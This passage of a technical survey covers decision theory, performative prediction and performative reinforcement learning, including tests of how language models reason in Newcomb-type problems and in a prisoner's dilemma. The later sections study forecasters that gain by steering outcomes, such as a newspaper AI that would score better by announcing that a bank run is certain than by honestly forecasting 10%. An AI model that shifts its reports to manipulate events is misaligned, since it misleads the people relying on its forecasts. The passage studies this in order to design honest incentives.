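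Aryal and colleagues separately tested how agents prepare for the worst case, using problems without predictors. In one of them, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines whose chances of paying out may change at every step in ways it cannot know. The chance is between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first machine and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always plays the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so even if the first machine kept paying more, because an adversary could be luring it into switching. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent that thought all the permitted chances equally likely would make the same choice.

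In another experiment, one machine pays out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In some worlds, called "risky", the agent occasionally loses 1,000 when it uses the better-paying machine. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agent starts with a specific probability, which may be badly wrong. Regret is the expected shortfall compared with an agent that knows which world it is in.

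| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the heavy losses of an overconfident Bayesian, but forgoes considerable payoff when the world is usually safe. The agent learns in this experiment, but nothing in the problem depends on its policy. None of the tests required an agent to learn how a predictor responds to it, which value-based learners fail to do in Newcomb's problem.

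### Language models

Large language models are trained on text, including arguments about these problems, before any training by reward, so they may not behave like an agent that learns only from its payoffs. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026) describes a check from June 2025 in which every model one-boxed in Newcomb's problem. It also reports that every major model of early 2026 one-boxes, smokes in the smoking lesion problem, and answers one third in the Sleeping Beauty problem. One-boxing and smoking together are consistent with functional decision theory, but not with evidential decision theory (EDT) or causal decision theory.

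A larger test, DTBench, contains 407 questions with correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and 130 that ask for the model's own view. According to Epoch AI, a team at Redwood Research created it, and Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. More capable models tend to give answers more favourable to EDT. Oesterheld and others first reported this trend, and Anthropic found it again when evaluating Claude Opus 4.7.

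A model may play a game differently from how it recommends playing in a thought experiment. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers for each decision. When the models weren't given a similarity score, all except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

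Six of the models defected at 0% similarity and cooperated more as similarity rose, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, its highest rate, but never at 100%. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection at every level.

Judging by their written reasoning, the models that cooperated mostly did so for their own benefit. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed the other player would otherwise defect. Kundu and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a solution concept. Suppose both players follow the same policy, and one considers switching to a different one. That player assumes the other will make the same switch with probability b, and otherwise keep the original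 policy. The original policy is a solution if no switch looks profitable under this assumption.

At b = 0 this is the test for a Nash equilibrium, so the policies that pass are the ratifiable ones. At b = 1 only the best shared policies pass. With the twins' payoffs from earlier (3 each for cooperating, 2 each for defecting, 5 for a lone defector), a cooperator who considers defecting expects 2b + 5(1 − b). This is less than the 3 from cooperating when b is above 2/3, so cooperation passes above 2/3 and defection passes below it. Kundu and colleagues also prove that in a two-player game, a policy that passes falls short of the best shared policy by at most (1 − b) times the range of possible payoffs.

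The concept helps the players only if b reflects how similar they really are, and the models were not good at checking this. Their cooperation hardly changed with the kind of test used to compute the score, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. When the models judged similarity themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated it as very similar to their own, and cooperated more reliably as a result. With the twins' payoffs, a model that believes b is 0.9 when it is really 0.5 will cooperate and expect to get 3, although by its own method of reasoning defection is the better choice at 0.5.

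## Do the same solution concepts apply when a deployed model changes its own data?

A model that only makes predictions can change what it predicts, because people act on its predictions. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give two examples from hospitals. If a model rates a patient as likely to be readmitted, staff may arrange extra care that keeps the patient out of hospital, so the prediction undermines itself. A prediction that a patient is likely to die can be self-fulfilling, because doctors may respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment.

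Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, describe it with a map from models to data. Let θ be a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that fix its predictions, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying it. A loss function measures the error on each data point. Two solution concepts follow:

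- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that this model induces.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest average loss when each model is judged on the data that it induces itself.

With loss in place of payoff, the stable model corresponds to the ratifiable policy and the optimal model to the best policy.

A simplified version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how stable and optimal predictions can differ. A model predicts heads with probability p, and the coin then lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2p. The loss is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The stable prediction is 0.75, which matches the true probability and has an average loss of 0.1875. The optimal prediction is about 0.833. It overstates the true probability, which is then about 0.767,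 but the average loss falls to about 0.183 because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

A survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), whose main title is also *Performative Prediction*, distinguishes two ways of lowering the loss. *Learning* means fitting the current data better, and *steering* means moving the data towards something easier to predict. Learning corresponds to the direct gain in the slope of V, and steering to the policy effect. At a stable model, learning can't lower the loss any further, but steering may. Refitting the model to current data tests whether it is stable. Confirming that it is optimal is harder, because current data generally don't show how people would respond to a different model.

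The analogy is exact for a policy with one decision point. With several states, a ratifiable policy must choose well in every state, including those it never reaches, where a stable policy may choose badly.

The analogy is looser for predictive models. A stable model only has to beat other models of the same type, such as other straight-line formulas, so it may still predict poorly. Also, a model's parameters are not probabilities, so averaging the parameters of two models gives a third model rather than a coin toss between them.

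### When retraining converges

Companies often deal with shifting data by retraining. They fit a model to the current data, deploy it, collect new data and repeat. The stable models are the fixed points of this process. Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem uses three quantities:

- *Sensitivity, ε.* If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the data distributions they induce are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the least average distance one must move probability to turn one into the other.
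- *Smoothness, β.* Moving a data point by a distance of 1 changes the slope of the loss, taken with respect to the parameters, by at most β.
- *Strong convexity, γ.* Moving the parameters by a distance of 1 raises the slope of the loss in that direction by at least γ. (This γ is not the discount factor.)

If ε is below γ/β, there is only one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. The proof compares what happens after deploying two models, θ and φ, a distance d apart.

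1. The two data distributions differ by at most εd.
2. The slope of the average loss at any given model therefore differs by at most βεd between them.
3. Take the model that fits φ's data best. The slope there is zero on φ's data (if the best fit is not at the edge of the permitted range), so it is at most βεd on θ's data.
4. Since the slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the model that fits θ's data best is at most βεd/γ away.

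Each round of retraining thus multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, retraining converges to a unique fixed point by Banach's fixed-point theorem.

Suppose a traffic service forecasts the number of cars on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is high. If the forecast is θ, the number of cars is 30 − 0.5θ when drivers respond weakly, 40 − θ when they respond moderately and 50 − 1.5θ when they respond strongly. Under squared loss, β and γ are both 2, so the theorem requires ε to be below 1. The stable forecast is 20 in all three cases, but retraining from a forecast of 24 gives different results.

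| Round | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| 2 | 21 | 24 | 29 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 16 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 20.25 | 24 | 40.25 |

In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that continuity is enough for a stable public forecast of a bounded quantity to exist. Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for models with any finite ε, if the loss is convex and continuous and the parameter set is compact. Neither result implies that retraining will find the fixed point.

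In the traffic example, anyone who knows how drivers respond can solve for the answer. With many parameters, this may be impractical. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that once εβ/γ exceeds 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which has no known efficient algorithm. This holds even for squared loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters. The hardness begins at values closer to 1 when greater accuracy is required.

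Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Finding the optimal model directly may be difficult even when retraining converges, because the loss that includes the model's influence on the data may not be convex.

### What retraining preserves

Strong feedback does not always destroy what a model has learned. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, supposes that each outcome has a part that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. A video's watch time might equal its quality plus 1.5 times the watch time that the platform predicted, since the platform promotes videos with high predictions. Ordinary retraining diverges here. Adding a penalty of δ times the squared prediction changes the update to

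new prediction = (quality + 1.5 × old prediction) / (1 + δ),

which converges for any δ above 0.5. With δ = 1, videos of quality 4 and 2 end up with predictions of 8 and 4. The actual watch times are 16 and 8, so the predictions are far too low, but they preserve the ratio between the videos.

Without the penalty, the stable predictions would be −8 and −4. Watch times cannot be negative, and these predictions also rank the better video lower. A model can therefore be stable without being informative about quality.

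Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining can reveal the feedback. If δ = 1, for example, the predictions for the better video might be 0, 2 and 3.5. The second change is 0.75 times the first, and multiplying 0.75 by 1 + δ gives the feedback strength, 1.5. The update equation then gives a quality of 4.

The ratio is preserved only if feedback is equally strong for all videos. Suppose a video of quality 4 has a feedback strength of 0.5 and one of quality 3 has a strength of 1.5. With δ = 1, their predictions converge to about 2.7 and 6, so the lower-quality video gets the higher prediction.

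### When no single model is stable

The data can also change abruptly when a prediction crosses a threshold. Public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, and in Wisconsin the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cut-off. In Perdomo and colleagues' minimal example, the outcome is 1 if the prediction θ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so no prediction is stable, just as no credence is stable for the sentence "my credence in this sentence is below 1/2". Under squared loss the optimal prediction is 1/2, with a loss of 0.25, but retraining on the latest data alternates between 0 and 1 for ever.

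*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the problem by allowing a mixture of models. The developer draws a model at random before each deployment, and the data respond to the model drawn. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. For example, choosing 0.5 or 0.49 with equal probability makes half of the outcomes 0 and half 1, and gives an average loss of 0.255. The best single model for those data predicts 0.5 and has a loss of 0.25, so the mixture is stable to within 0.005.

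Simple learning rules can find such mixtures. Retraining on all past data, starting from a prediction of 0, produces the predictions 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. Farina and Perdomo prove that an even mixture of all the models an algorithm has deployed becomes stable as the algorithm's average regret vanishes, where regret is its excess loss over the best single model in hindsight. They need no assumption about how the data respond.

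This kind of stability is weaker than ratifiability. Whenever the developer deploys 0.49, the outcome is 1, so a prediction of 1 would have been better. This gain doesn't count against stability, because a replacement prediction is also scored on the cases where the outcome is 0.

These algorithms may need to deploy very many models, which is a problem for a company that can release only a few dozen a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce the number to roughly d × log(1/e), where d is the number of parameters and e is the permitted error. If εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture their algorithm finds also gives a single stable model. This holds even when εβ/γ = 1, where retraining can alternate between models forever.

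### Policies that change their environment

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended these ideas to agents that act over many steps. They define stable and optimal policies in the same way, and show that the two can differ even with one state and two acts. If the agent takes the first act with probability p, the reward is 0.5 − 0.2p for the first act and 0.5 + 0.2p for the second. Always taking the second act is stable and yields 0.5, while the optimal policy takes the first act a quarter of the time and yields 0.525 on average.

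Mandal and colleagues nevertheless aimed for stable policies because they wanted to understand retraining, which requires data only from the current environment. Finding an optimal policy requires accounting for how the environment would respond to other policies, and in related Stackelberg games, computing the leader's best commitment is NP-hard.

When the retrained model is a policy, its expected payoff in a fixed environment with one decision is linear in the act probabilities. Unlike squared loss, this payoff has no curvature, so γ is zero and no positive sensitivity satisfies the bound. In asymmetric Death in Damascus, retraining jumps back and forth between the two cities, even though going to Aleppo with probability 2/3 is both ratifiable and best.

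Mandal and colleagues add curvature by subtracting a penalty that grows with the squared frequency of each act in each state. Suppose the penalty in Damascus is λ/2 times the sum of the two squared probabilities, and let a be the probability of going to Aleppo. Retraining then gives

new a = 1/2 + (10 − 15a)/(2λ),

which converges if λ is above 7.5. But the penalty also pulls the policy towards even odds. With λ = 8, a converges to about 0.58 instead of 2/3, and a larger λ brings it closer to 1/2.

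The general theorem can require a much larger penalty. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of only 0.001 for both rewards and transitions, λ must exceed about 197,000. If the reward per step is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the penalty would far outweigh it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may converge with a smaller λ. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the approach to environments with a linear structure and bounds the distance between stable and optimal policies.

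### An algorithm for the optimal policy

In October 2025, *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* gave the first algorithm proved to reach an optimal policy in a polynomial number of steps. The algorithm changes the current policy slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, and evaluates each version in the environment it induces. The difference between the two values gives an estimate of the slope of V in that direction, including the policy effect. The algorithm averages many such estimates and then changes the policy slightly in the direction that increases V. In Newcomb's problem it would move towards one-boxing, whereas retraining would move to two-boxing.

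The guarantee assumes that rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy, and that every policy visits every state sufficiently often. The objective also includes a bonus for randomising, which must be strong enough to outweigh the environment's response. If it is, every policy that passes the slope test is optimal for this objective, including the one the algorithm finds. Reaching an error of e takes on the order of 1/e⁴ policy evaluations, ignoring a logarithmic factor, so cutting the error to a tenth multiplies the evaluations by about 10,000.

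### Local and global stability

The September 2026 paper *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* examines what mixtures of policies can achieve without the sensitivity assumption. A mixture is globally stable if no single replacement policy would do better on average in the environments the mixture induces. Local stability weights a replacement's gains in each state by how often the deployed policy visits that state, not by how often the replacement would. For a single policy, this amounts to checking only small policy changes with the environment fixed.

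Local stability is always achievable, even if the environment responds abruptly to small changes in the policy. One algorithm raises the probabilities of acts with high act values in each state, and does so faster in states that it visits more often. An even mixture of the policies it has deployed approaches local stability. But guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 takes about 3.5 million deployments with ten states, two acts, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1 per step.

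Global stability may be impossible even for mixtures. In the paper's example, an agent must survive a series of steps to earn anything. The same one of two acts is safe at every step, and the environment chooses the safe act that leaves the deployed policy worse off. Suppose there are ten steps and the unsafe act is always fatal. An agent can mix two policies that each choose between the acts at nearly even odds, so that each act is the safe one half the time. It survives with a probability of about 1/1,024. Changing its act at one step doubles its chance of survival in one environment and reduces it to zero in the other, so the average doesn't improve. But always taking the first act would succeed half the time. The paper proves that every mixture leaves a substantial global gap in this example.

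A mixture can come close to global stability if the transition probabilities always stay within a range of size r around a fixed reference, even if they jump within that range and the rewards vary freely. The remaining gap is at most γr/(1 − γ)³, where γ is now the discount factor. For γ = 0.9 and r = 0.001, this bound is 0.9, out of a maximum total reward of 10. The paper also proves a lower bound on the gap for learners that have observed a limited number of runs. That bound is only about 0.001 for these numbers, so such learners cannot avoid some gap, but it could be far smaller than 0.9.

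### Forecasters who can influence events

When a prediction is meant to inform people, the optimal model may be the wrong target. In the coin example, the optimal model predicts heads with probability 83%, although the true probability is 77%. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues examine this problem for human experts and for AI systems that only answer questions in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters who cannot affect the outcome with their reports maximise their expected score only by reporting their true beliefs. If a report can affect the outcome, an honest report is a fixed point p = f(p), where f(p) is the probability of the event after a forecast of p.

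Under squared error, an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 1/2),

where f′(p) is the rate at which the forecast moves the true probability. The report is honest only if it has no influence at the margin or equals 1/2. For the coin, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.333, which gives the error of 0.067. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for broad classes of randomly chosen smooth influence, an optimal report that rules out no outcome is almost never a fixed point.

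In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all be honest. A forecast of 1 has the lowest expected squared error, and a run then occurs with probability 0.946. The AI would score better by announcing that a run is certain than by honestly forecasting a 10% chance of one.

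A different scoring rule can help if there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence is bounded. Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the optimal report arbitrarily close to the forecaster's belief. But under these rules, an error near one probability might cost millions of dollars and a similar error near another only a few cents. They prove that every rule with this guarantee has such uneven stakes. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the optimal report arbitrarily close to the forecaster's belief for all influence of a given strength.

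Changing what the forecaster optimises works better. If the forecaster treats f(p) as fixed while choosing p, a strictly proper rule makes only fixed points stable. Retraining and repeated gradient steps both treat f(p) as fixed, and they lead to honest reports when they converge. A learner that minimises regret also becomes accurate if its regret is measured by comparing its forecasts with alternatives on the outcomes that actually occurred. Prediction markets come close to a fixed point if each trader has little influence on the market forecast, because no trader then gains much by steering events.

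Unlike FixDT, these procedures do not select the fixed point with the best consequences. In the bank example, retraining from a forecast below 0.6 converges to 0.1, and retraining from a forecast above 0.6 converges to 0.9. The starting forecast therefore determines whether a bank run becomes likely, even though 0.1 and 0.9 are both honest forecasts.
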